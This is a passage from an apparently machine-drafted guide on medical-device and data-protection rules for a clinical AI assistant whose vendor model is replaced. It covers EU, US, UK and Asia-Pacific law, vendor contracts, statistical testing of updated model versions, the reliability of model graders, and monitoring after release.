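The Commission has proposed revising the MDR to introduce predetermined change control plans, but the proposal is not yet law. A manufacturer could agree on a plan with its notified body and then make the listed changes without seeking approval again. This would bring the MDR closer to the AI Act and to American practice.

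#### Devices on the market before August 2028

The transitional rule for designs already on the market applies only until there is a significant change to the design. The AI Act does not define "significant change", but under one of its recitals the term means the same in substance as "substantial modification".

If the company replaces the model in Function B in 2029 and the change is significant, the high-risk requirements apply to the whole system, including its unchanged parts.

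The company might avoid this by writing the swap into its device file before 2028, because the definition excludes changes planned in the "initial conformity assessment". However, a device certified earlier went through that assessment under the MDR alone, and no authority has settled whether it counts. Including the plan takes little effort and may help, but the company's schedule should not depend on this argument succeeding.

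#### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

Separately, fine-tuning can make a company the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, and not just of a system built on one. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, this happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. If the company does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, it can use a threshold of a third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10<sup>25</sup> for one with systemic risk.

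The fine-tuning of Function A falls far below this threshold. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed. For a model with nine billion parameters and three passes through 20,000 summaries of about 1,000 tokens each, that is about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Hospitals and small companies are therefore very unlikely to become model providers by fine-tuning. If one did, its duties as a model provider would cover only its own modification.

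Staying below the threshold does not make the fine-tuning an insignificant change to a device. That still depends on what happens to the output.

### Replacing the withdrawn model

The company has to move all three functions from the withdrawn version to a new one. The table assumes that Function B obtained a De Novo in the United States, that Function C follows UpDoc's design, and that no authorised plan covers the swap.

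| Function | San Diego | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| A: discharge summary | No FDA application, if it is still only summarising | No approval if it is not a device |
| B: treatment suggestion | New 510(k) very likely | Notified body review, and a new AI Act assessment likely after August 2028 |
| C: insulin advice | New 510(k) likely, unless code already controls the serious risks | Notified body review, with a stronger case that the change is not substantial |

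The company still has to check Function A. The new model may add a likely diagnosis or a suggested drug where the old one kept to the notes, and this would weaken the company's case that the function is not a device. The company also has to check again that Function A does not interfere with Functions B and C.

The narrower American version of Function B, which FDA might not treat as a device, needs a similar check. If the new model tends to recommend one treatment where the old one listed four, the function may no longer qualify for the exclusion.

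For the authorised Function B, the new model replaces the core algorithm of a product that can cause serious harm. The company can use its own earlier version as the predicate, so it does not need a second De Novo. It could ask for a PCCP in the same submission to make the next replacement easier.

Function C is the hardest to decide. The dosing code stays the same, so the main risks are that the new model records a wrong reading or misses a description of dangerously low blood sugar. If the app already shows each reading back to the patient, ordinary code rejects implausible values, and the clinician's limits cap the dose, the company can argue that these safeguards control the new model's mistakes about numbers.

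The company's answer to question 4 may decide the matter. If the system prompt tells the model when to send a patient to hospital, the prompt is a safeguard against serious harm. Rewriting it for the new model changes that safeguard, so the company will probably need a new 510(k). If the app instead uses a fixed checklist of symptoms to decide when to send a patient to hospital, rewriting the prompt matters less. The company therefore has a regulatory reason, as well as a clinical one, to keep its safeguards outside the model.

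While it waits for clearance, the company can switch off the conversation and let patients enter their readings by hand. This works only if the cleared device included manual entry, as UpDoc's does. Function B has no such fallback, so doctors would have to go without that function.

In Munich, the company should tell its notified body about both functions as soon as it hears of the withdrawal. It should ask for a written answer on whether the change is significant under the MDR and, if the date has passed, substantial under the AI Act. The MDR sets no general deadline for reviewing a change, so the product could be unavailable in Munich for longer than in San Diego.

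### Contract terms that buy time

The most useful contract term is a long period of notice before the vendor retires a version. FDA's review of UpDoc's 510(k) took 85 days. If a company takes three months to test a new model and prepare its application, it needs about six months in total, and longer if FDA asks for more data. Versions normally last twelve to eighteen months, so a company that starts work on the day of release could use the new model for only six to twelve months. A plan that removes the FDA review would halve the six months of preparation.

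Hall Render advises companies to look at versioning, update notices, audit rights and contingency planning in their vendor contracts. For the assistant, the company should ask for:

- a named version that the vendor will not alter, with a minimum lifetime
- at least six months' notice of retirement, and longer for the European product
- a period in which the old and new versions both run, so that the company can compare them on the same cases
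- notice of changes to the vendor's filters, default settings and screening of prompts, which pinning may not cover
- a version identifier with every response, for the company's logs
- the documents that FDA or a notified body will want, or permission to refer to a master file.

The vendor may refuse most of this, particularly if the customer is small. The company can then choose a vendor with a better retirement policy, even if its model scores slightly lower, or run a model with downloadable weights. It should also test a second vendor's model before it needs one. If it does none of these, it is promising hospitals a stable device without controlling how long the main component will remain available.

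### Data-law checks before the switch

An update that needs no device approval can still violate data protection law. In San Diego, the company must confirm that the vendor's business associate agreement covers the new version and the service that delivers it, and that the retention setting still applies. A new vendor needs its own agreement before it receives any records, even for testing. The hospital and the company should both update their risk analyses.

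In Munich the company must tell the hospital about a new sub-processor in time for the hospital to object. The hospital then reviews its impact assessment and, if the vendor's name or country has changed, its privacy notice. It must also check where the new version runs, since a model may be available in American data centres before European ones. The old vendor's C5 attestation and secrecy commitment do not cover a new vendor.

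If the company fine-tuned the old model for Function A, it must check one more thing. The tuned version may disappear with its base model, and the company would then have to train again on the hospitals' summaries. It must confirm that it still has a legal ground to use them for training. It must also use the current training set, which excludes the records of patients who have since objected, because an old backup could put those records into the new model.

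## Testing an updated model and watching it after release

Before the company moves Function B to the vendor's new model, it needs evidence that the new version's suggestions are about as good as the old one's, or better. FDA or a notified body will ask for this evidence if the change needs approval, and the hospitals have reason to ask for it even if the change doesn't. A newer model usually does better on average, but it can still fail on cases the old one handled correctly.

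### What a new version changes

Changing the model can matter more than months of work on prompts. Hyperscribe is software that turns a recorded consultation into entries in the patient's record. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested seven versions of it on 823 cases, using scoring criteria written by twenty clinicians. The first four versions, which differed in their prompts and data formats, had median scores of 83% to 84%. The fifth used the latest foundation models and scored 94.7%. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes Hyperscribe.

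Other changes are harder to see. In *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 transcripts of 321 follow-up calls from a heart study in China and asked it questions such as whether the patient had been in hospital. They ran the same test on three dates.

| | September 2023 | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
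| Agreement with trained staff | 87.5% | 83.4% | 87.3% |
| Correct when the answer was yes | 96.1% | 94.7% | 91.7% |
| Correct when the answer was no | 90.8% | 80.8% | 97.5% |

Overall agreement was almost the same at the end as at the start, but GPT-4 was missing about twice as many of the "yes" answers by the end. If a missed event is worse than a false alarm, the later version was more dangerous.

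Results can also change over time in different ways for different types of question. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* put 51 two-option questions to ChatGPT-4 and repeated them after 15 and 180 days. It got 47 right, then 46, then 50. On multiple-choice questions, it peaked at 15 days and fell below its starting point by day 180. Some updates change little. *Performance stability despite iteration* (Wang, Qin and Wu, 2026) found broadly stable results across successive versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 Chinese licensing questions. Exam scores are weak evidence of how a product handles a real record, though. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models scored higher on average but varied so much that a recent release date was not a reliable guide to clinical performance.

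*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studies negative flips, which are answers that were right before an update and wrong after it. In a test of short computer programs, the older versions of several small open models solved between 121 and 296 problems, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of those. None of the warning signals tested, such as the model's own confidence, worked best for every task and update. The company therefore has to test the new version on cases with known answers.

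### Fixing the test in advance

A locked test set is a collection of cases that nobody uses to develop the product. For Function B, each case could contain a patient's record, a doctor's question and the treatments that a panel of specialists would accept. The engineers should adapt the system prompt to the new model on a separate development set. If they keep adjusting the prompt until the model answers the locked cases correctly, the final score shows only how well the prompt fits those cases.

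Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how misleading such scores can be. Sunaryono accepted every update that improved a model's score on the data used to choose it, then checked the update on data held out from the start. Depending on the collection, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the model they replaced. Among updates that gained half a point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. Sunaryono also tested a stricter rule, choosing updates on one part of the data, judging them on another, and requiring the low end of the estimated gain to exceed a minimum. On 12 clinical tasks, this rule cut the share of false improvements from 20% to zero. The study used conventional prediction models, but choosing the best of many prompts creates the same problem.

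Public exam questions make a poor locked test set. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* retested GPT-4 on mock papers for the British medical licensing exam and warned that the model might have found them online, since it could search the web. The company should build its test cases from hospital records and make sure the vendor is not allowed to train on them.

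Medical knowledge also changes. *AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline and rescored its stored replies. If the company corrects its answer key, it must rescore both versions of Function B in the same way.

The company also has to write down beforehand what result it will accept, because after seeing the results it could choose a margin wide enough to pass. For example, it might allow the new version to be at most 2 percentage points less accurate than the old one. This margin is a clinical judgement that the company has to defend to the assessor. It also has to be measured from the version FDA last cleared. If each update were compared only with the one before it, five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass and leave the product 7.5 points less accurate.

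### Comparing two versions of Function B

In this invented test, both versions answer the same 1,000 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 890 | 30 | 920 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new version gains 40 cases and loses 30, so it is 10 cases, or 1.0 percentage point, better. To find out how much of that could be chance, the company calculates the standard error of the difference from the cases on which the versions disagree:

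√(40 + 30 − 10² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.0084, or 0.84 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from −0.6 to +2.6 points. The low end is above −2, so the new version passes. The interval includes zero, so the company cannot claim that the new version is more accurate, and under Sunaryono's rule it would reject the update. That rule suits a company that can keep its old model, but this one must replace a model the vendor is withdrawing and only needs to show that the replacement is not materially worse.

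Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. If the versions had earned the same scores on two separate sets of 1,000 cases, the interval would run from −1.3 to +3.3.

Doctors should still read the 30 lost cases. If several involve the same mistake, such as ignoring poor kidney function, the engineers can correct the prompt. They would then need fresh locked cases for the next test, because they used these to correct the prompt.

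#### Subgroups

Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 patients have severe kidney disease. In this group the new version gains 2 cases and loses 6, a fall of 5 points. The interval runs from −11.8 to +1.8, so the new version fails the 2-point margin. The formula is rough with only eight disagreements, but the new version would also fail under a more exact method, because the 5-point fall is itself larger than the margin.

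The result does not prove that the new version is worse for these patients, because the interval includes zero. The company can test on more of them or exclude them from Function B's intended use until it has better evidence. If the two versions disagree on 10% of cases and score the same overall, the company needs about 960 cases to rule out a 2-point loss. Few hospitals could supply that many for every subgroup. The company should pick the groups where it has reason to expect problems, and set a wider margin for them in advance if it can justify one.

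#### Serious errors

A margin on accuracy counts all mistakes equally, so the company needs a separate limit for serious errors. Suppose doctors check 300 answers from the new version and find no serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1%. At that rate, a hospital whose doctors make 10,000 requests a year could see almost 100 serious errors. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases with no serious errors.

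#### Repeated runs

The same prompt can produce different answers, so the company should run each case several times. *AI in respiratory care* asked six chatbots the same 60 two-option questions on seven days. ChatGPT-5 got between 54 and 58 right each day, with no trend. A single run could make an unchanged model look several points better or worse.

Repeating a test catches some rare errors but not all. If the model gives one patient a dangerous dose in one run out of 20, five runs will miss the error 77% of the time. Five runs of 200 cases are also not equivalent to 1,000 cases, because they add no new patients. The company could count a case as right only if all five answers are acceptable, so that a dangerous answer fails the case even when the other four are good.

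### Doctors and model graders

Running 1,000 cases five times on each of two versions produces 10,000 answers, which would take doctors 500 hours to mark at three minutes each. Many developers therefore use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's answers. Hyperscribe's clinicians spent 919 hours on their scoring criteria, but after that, testing each new version cost about $3,600 in computing.

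*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found moderate to strong agreement between model graders and experts in many settings, with large differences by task, scoring criteria and model. Graders seem to do best on narrow questions. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used a panel of three model graders to judge whether a model gave in to a simulated emergency patient. On 95 conversations, the panel's agreement with two doctors, measured by kappa, was 0.96 and 0.94, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the panel never labeled a conversation as avoiding the question, while the doctors gave that label to 5% and 11% of the conversations.

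Language models that grade answers do worse when they have to notice what is missing. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three such graders on whether answers to patients left out something important. The graders scored between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. Doctors using the graders to choose which answers to review would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. When grader and doctor agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time. The strongest grader was GPT-5 Mini, so current models may do better, but a company would have to show that.

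Doctors are not a perfect standard either. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored 300 diagnoses and agreed with the original expert panels more closely than a second group of human scorers did, although that group rescored only 30 cases. This makes it harder to dismiss model graders outright, and it means the company should have at least two doctors mark the validation cases independently.

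Using several graders does not replace that step. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of conversations with users showing signs of psychosis, the majority vote of three graders reached a kappa of 0.74 with clinicians, compared with 0.75 for the best single grader. The jury's agreement on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that all four of its graders were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on a sample of 50 answers.

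The company should therefore validate its grader separately for each criterion, on answers that doctors have already marked. Overall agreement is a weak measure when most answers are right. In the example, a grader that passed every answer would agree with the doctors on 93% of the new version's cases. Innolitics has proposed auditing graders against acceptance rates above 95%, which such a grader would only just miss. The share of dangerous answers that the grader catches is a better measure. If it catches 45 of 50, there may still be dangerous answers when it reports none.

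The company should also keep the grader on a fixed version. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested language models that grade search results. When one grader moved from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, it got 6.7% of its previously correct verdicts wrong. Moving it back lost 21.8% of the verdicts that were correct under Llama 3.1. If the grader has to change between tests, the company should use the new grader to rescore the answers from both the old and the updated model.

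### Monitoring after release

A locked test covers only the situations its designers thought of. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Such plans will matter much more if FDA ever accepts less evidence before sale in return for closer monitoring.

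#### Shadow deployment

Before the switch, the company can run the new version in shadow, hidden from doctors, while the old one answers them. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes how researchers at Stanford did this with twelve prediction models inside the hospital's record system. Shadow deployment shows how the new version handles real records, including incomplete ones, but not how doctors react to its suggestions. It also fits Function C badly, because patients reply to the old version's messages, so after the first exchange the new version would be answering replies to messages it didn't write.

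#### Retesting and drift alarms

After the switch, the company can rerun a fixed set of cases on a schedule. Innolitics asked FDA in 2024 whether nightly reruns would be enough to catch a cloud vendor changing a model without notice. Nightly tests need a sensible alarm threshold, because if chance alone sets off the alarm on 5% of nights, the company will get about 18 false alarms a year and staff may start to ignore them. Rerunning fixed cases also won't detect that the hospital has begun treating different patients or that a guideline has changed.

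Drift alarms track figures from live use that can be measured without knowing the correct answer, such as the length of answers or the share of suggestions that doctors accept. They can reveal a sudden change within hours. However, an error that looks like a normal answer will not trigger them, and a high acceptance rate may only mean that doctors have stopped checking.

Some patterns appear only when the company compares errors across the assistant's functions. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of three summarising tools that each occasionally omit information. The errors look random in each tool, but together they show that the model drops facts when the input is too long. Similarly, the assistant could misread a number in a discharge summary and a patient's glucose reading for the same reason.

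#### Review by doctors

Doctors should regularly review a sample of real answers rather than rely on user complaints, because users don't report errors they haven't noticed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends combining random and high-risk samples, and including answers that a grader in the live system has rejected. For Function B, this includes the answers the filter blocked.

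Sampling will still miss most rare harms. If five of the year's 10,000 suggestions contain a serious error and doctors review 500 at random, they have only about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

According to *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring plan at Stanford Health Care specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. A hypothetical plan for Function B could look like this.

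| Check | How often | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 fixed cases | Every night | More than 4 points below the baseline two nights running | Company compares model version, filter and prompt with the release record |
| 40 random and 40 high-risk answers | Every month | Any serious error | Company's medical lead decides the same day whether to switch off |
| Refusals, answer length, acceptance rate | Every day | Outside the range of the first three months | Company and hospital look for a change in the model or the records |
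| Failed searches of the record | Continuously | More than 1% of requests | Hospital's IT department checks the connection |

#### Rollback

To roll back to the previous version, the company has to restore the prompt, retrieval settings and filter along with the model, since it tested them together. This works only while the vendor still offers the old model, so the company should release the new version months before the vendor retires the old one.

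Sheng and Lu tested a partial rollback that sends only the riskiest questions to the old model. Most of their warning signals require access to the model's internal calculations, which a company renting a closed model does not have.

Turning Function B off is the last resort, and it becomes harder the longer doctors have relied on it. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that staff regularly practise important tasks without AI. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help patients who have already received bad advice. To find them, the hospital needs to know which version answered each request.

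### The privacy cost of monitoring

Every method that uses real cases creates more copies of patients' records. Shadow deployment sends each record to a model twice. A grader from a second vendor is more independent, but it adds another company that needs its own data contracts for both hospitals. The Function C incident, in which a debugging log was exposed, shows the risk of keeping data even for sensible reasons.

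The company can log the time, the software versions and a reference to the request, and leave the notes in the hospital's record. For the monthly sample, the hospital can retrieve the notes, let its own doctors review them and delete the copies afterwards. But the record may have changed since the request, so the reviewers may not see exactly the text the model received. For high-risk answers, it may be worth keeping the full prompt for a few months under strict access controls.

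The locked test set also contains patient data, unless it is truly anonymous. If a Munich patient successfully objects, the company has to remove that patient's case and recalculate the old version's score without it, which it can do only if it has kept the result for each case.

The hospitals in San Diego and Munich could learn from each other's errors, but *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that separate data stores may limit monitoring across organisations. The hospitals can still exchange error counts and descriptions of faults without sharing patients' notes, but they should leave out details that could identify someone, such as a rare diagnosis.

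## The United Kingdom and other countries

If the company also wants to sell its assistant in London, Seoul and Toronto, it can reuse much of the evidence it collected for San Diego and Munich, but each country applies its own device test and patient data rules.

### Device law in Great Britain

England, Scotland and Wales use the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that the MDR replaced. The regulator is the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Northern Ireland follows the EU MDR. A device in Great Britain can carry either the British UKCA mark or a CE mark. To carry the UKCA mark, a device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body.

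The old directives classify software far more leniently than Rule 11 of the MDR does. Under them, software is in class I unless a specific rule moves it up. The most relevant rule puts software in class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis". In Munich, Function B needs a notified body, but in London the company could argue that it belongs in class I because it suggests a treatment for a condition the doctor has already diagnosed.

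That argument is risky. The MHRA's July guidance on scribes, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), counts software as allowing direct diagnosis if it provides decisive information for a diagnosis, or if its maker claims that it supports a clinician's diagnostic work. One example it gives is software that estimates the probability of a disease when doctors will rely on that estimate to choose treatment. Function B reads the whole record and could easily do the same, so the company should plan for class IIa.

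The MHRA published a draft reform, the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, on 8 May. According to Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* (2026), most software would stay in class I even though the other classification rules would move closer to the EU's. The draft would also prohibit misleading claims about a device and introduce predetermined change control plans for software. An approved body would have to approve each plan. The plans would help only manufacturers of devices in class IIa and above, because a class I manufacturer has no approved body and already decides for itself whether a new model is acceptable.

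In May, Latham & Watkins expected the regulations to be adopted in December 2026 and to take effect in June 2027. Manufacturers would then have up to three years to adapt (Hill, *MHRA publishes draft statutory instrument*, 2026). A larger change may follow, because in September the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for devices (Healthcare Today, *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled*, 2026).

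### Accepting foreign approvals

A CE mark is the easiest way into the British market. Under the current rules, Great Britain accepts until 30 June 2030 devices certified under the MDR, and until 30 June 2028 most of those still relying on the older directives. On 21 October 2026 the MHRA announced that it would remove the time limit for devices that comply with the MDR. *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition* (Law, 2026) describes this as shelving the plan to require a separate British mark by 2030. The change still needs legislation and Parliament's approval (EconoTimes, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*, 2026).

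Elaine Gemmell, a regulatory specialist quoted in InnoScot Health's *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, welcomed an end to double approval, which she said affected around 90% of devices. However, Great Britain will accept devices under rules it no longer helps to write. In its *Explanatory Memorandum* on the Commission's proposal to revise the MDR, the UK government acknowledges that changes made for Northern Ireland may also reach Great Britain through CE-marked devices. If the EU moves some decision-support software down to class I, those products could reach British hospitals without any outside review.

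The draft regulations would add a second way to reach the market for devices authorised in the United States, Canada or Australia. Latham & Watkins describes three routes. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk eligible devices would declare compliance and register, while those on the other two routes would need a Certificate of International Reliance from an approved body. Devices would not need a UKCA mark, according to Hogan Lovells' *UK medical devices reform*.

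This route matters for software because the government dropped an earlier plan to exclude products cleared through an American 510(k), according to Trust's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes, IVD changes, UDI approach*. A version of Function C cleared with UpDoc as its predicate could therefore qualify, but Latham & Watkins expects the route to open in 2028.

### Scribes and summarisers in the NHS

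MHRA's July guidance uses nine examples to explain when an AI scribe becomes a device, a question that FDA and the EU have left open. Software that transcribes a consultation, summarises it, or turns it into structured data for the doctor to check is not a device. Software that drafts a discharge summary from the patient's record for a doctor to edit is also not a device, provided that it adds no new information to influence the doctor's decisions. Function A matches this last example almost exactly.

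Software that suggests billing or diagnosis codes also stays outside device law if it only matches codes to terms used in the conversation. Tandem Health obtained a class IIa certificate in the EU for a coding assistant, so the same kind of feature may need outside review in one market but not in the other.

The remaining examples are medical devices. One is a scribe with an "insights" button that offers diagnoses or treatments, though its maker warns that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis. Another only summarises, but its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A third orders follow-up tests without asking a clinician. A general disclaimer does not exempt a product if its maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

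For the MHRA, misuse by users or unintended output does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose. The manufacturer must still design the product to behave consistently with its stated purpose, and may rely on warnings only after taking design and other protective measures. This seems fairer than treating every failed safeguard as evidence of intent.

The Royal College of Physicians objected to leaving some scribes unregulated. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, it notes that suppliers previously had to register their products as class I devices before joining the NHS's list of self-certified scribes. Class I registration is a modest safeguard because nobody checks the product first, but it brings a legal duty to monitor the product and report serious incidents. A hospital using an unregistered scribe has to obtain those commitments by contract.

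The old condition may still apply. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, written after the guidance came out, still advised that suppliers generally need device registration to join the list. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* tells hospitals to examine what their chosen product can do and check that it has the right certification. England also has two mandatory clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the organisation that installs it. Both apply whether or not the software is a device. In London, Function A would therefore need a hazard log and a named clinical safety officer, but no certificate.

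### The AI Airlock

The MHRA's AI Airlock is a regulatory sandbox where companies test products against the existing rules with the regulator's advice. After a pilot, the second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven technologies, including an AI note-taker, according to the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Participants included Tortus, which makes an AI note-taker, the online clinic Numan, and Panakeia, which analyses cancer tissue.

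The programme's main finding, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report*, is that regulatory frameworks designed for traditional medical technologies were not built to answer the questions AI raises. The programme provides weaker evidence on how safe the products are. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* explains that the companies carried out all the tests and analysed the results themselves, although MHRA helped to frame the questions and advised on test methods. Taking part in the programme does not authorise a product.

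### The National Commission

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The Commission drew on the Airlock's findings, heard from more than 12,000 people and reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its proposals, and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* gives more detail.

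The Commission's boldest idea is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates that British learner drivers put on their cars. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, in hospitals that could show they were ready for it, and would be authorised more fully if it performed well in practice. FDA's discussion paper similarly proposes requiring less evidence before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The British version also limits who can use the product while its performance is uncertain, which protects patients better than monitoring alone.

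The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise planned changes in advance and to reconsider how many AI products can enter class I on the manufacturer's own declaration. It asks for continuous monitoring, a way for the public to search for safety information about a particular device, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. Contracts would state which risk controls are the manufacturer's responsibility and which are the hospital's, so that front-line staff are not left to manage all the risks after installation.

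In earlier research for the Commission, 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at scale.

*UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 of the Commission's recommendations on 6 October. This commits ministers to a policy direction but does not change manufacturers' duties. The draft regulations, which were written before the Commission reported, will probably be the first binding rules to reflect any of the recommendations.

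### UK data law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amends it, and most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. A London hospital still needs the same two legal grounds for each prompt as the Munich hospital.

**Automated decisions.** The Act relaxes the general limits on significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement, but keeps strict limits on such decisions when they are based on health data. Function C therefore needs the same consent in London as in Munich.

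The Act's definition of scientific research explicitly includes commercial work, so a company could argue that fine-tuning a model on discharge summaries is research. The company would still owe patients the common law duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. To train on identifiable NHS records without patients' consent, it would normally need approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006.

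**Transfers abroad.** The government may now approve transfers to a country if its protection is "not materially lower" than the UK's, a looser test than the EU's. American companies can receive British data if they have joined the UK extension to the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The extension relies on the same principles and on the FTC, so the *Slaughter* ruling raises doubts about it too. In December 2025 the EU renewed for six years its decision that British data protection is adequate, so the Munich and London hospitals can exchange records without standard contractual clauses.

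### South Korea

South Korea has gone further than most countries in regulating this technology. In January 2025, its Ministry of Food and Drug Safety issued a guideline on approving medical devices that use generative AI, including large language models. The Digital Medical Products Act, which gives software devices a separate legal framework, took effect the same month.

Software that analyses a patient's data to diagnose or treat is a device. Software that only helps a doctor find known treatments may not be. The ministry once took that view of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments from published evidence. Function B does more than find known treatments, because it reads the patient's notes and proposes one treatment, so the company should expect to need approval. A CE mark or an FDA clearance does not replace that approval.

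In principle, the Act's implementing rules allow a company to submit a plan of future changes, which the ministry reviews along with the device. The company should ask the ministry whether such a plan can cover a replacement model from an outside vendor. South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, took effect in January 2026. It counts medical devices among its high-impact uses and requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI.

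Patient data may leave South Korea with consent or on several other grounds, including some outsourced processing that the hospital discloses in its privacy policy. But a hospital that stores electronic medical records outside its own premises must keep the system and its backups in the country. A prompt that the vendor deletes immediately may not count as storage, but a retrieval database of copied notes probably does.

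### Canada

Health Canada's 2019 guidance on software uses four criteria similar to the FDA's. Software is not a device if it works with medical information, does not process images or signals, only supports decisions, and is not meant to replace a clinician's judgement. Unlike the American exclusion, the Canadian one can also cover software that supports patients. A Function B that presented options with their sources might fall outside device law, but one that gave a single answer would be harder to defend as decision support.

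In Canada, medical devices in classes II to IV need a licence. Health Canada's guidance on machine-learning devices, finalized in February 2025, lets a manufacturer include a predetermined change control plan in its application and make the changes listed in the plan without amending the licence. A federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

In Canada, privacy law for hospitals comes mainly from the provinces. Ontario does not require patient records to stay in the country, but a hospital remains responsible for them when a contractor handles them elsewhere. Quebec requires a privacy assessment before personal information leaves the province.

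### Australia

Australia has an exemption that falls between the American and European approaches. It covers decision support that does not analyse images or signals, serves only health professionals and does not replace their judgement. Such software is still a device, but the manufacturer need not enter it in the national register. The manufacturer must still notify the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), meet the basic safety principles and report serious incidents. Function B might qualify, but Function C could not because its user is a patient. The TGA has been reviewing its software rules since 2025, so a company should check the exemption's current wording. The TGA accepts approvals from several foreign authorities, including the FDA and European notified bodies, as evidence for its own decision.

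An Australian government review, the TGA's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), found a lack of high-quality, up-to-date guidance on introducing AI into health care. It suggested guidance on judging whether a tool suits a particular setting and on monitoring its accuracy. Australia has no general scheme for approving planned updates in advance.

Australian hospitals may send patient data abroad if they take reasonable steps to ensure the recipient follows Australian privacy principles, and they generally remain liable if it does not. But the operators and contractors of My Health Record, the national system of patient records, may not hold or process its records outside the country. An assistant that searches that system would need a model running in Australia.

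### Japan

Japan regulates software as a device if its purpose is diagnosis, treatment or prevention and a malfunction could affect a patient's health. Software equivalent to the lowest risk class is exempt. A model that works out a treatment from an individual patient's data is likely to be a device, while one that only displays published guidelines is probably not. Since 2018, the health ministry has held that a doctor remains responsible for the final decision when using AI.

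Japan was early to write advance approval of changes into its device law. Since September 2020, manufacturers have been able to get a change plan confirmed and then make the planned changes after submitting a notification, without a full new review.

Japan normally requires a patient's consent before their data is sent to a company abroad, unless the company is in the EU or the UK, whose data protection Japan recognises as adequate, or has committed to equivalent protection. Government guidelines for medical information systems also call for the data to remain subject to Japanese law.

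### China

In China, whether software counts as a medical device depends heavily on the kind of data it uses. Under classification principles from 2021, software is a device if its core function is to process data from medical devices, such as scans or heart traces, for a medical purpose. If it helps doctors make decisions with an algorithm that is not yet well established, it goes into class III, the highest. Software that works from patients' descriptions of symptoms or the written conclusions of test reports is not a device.

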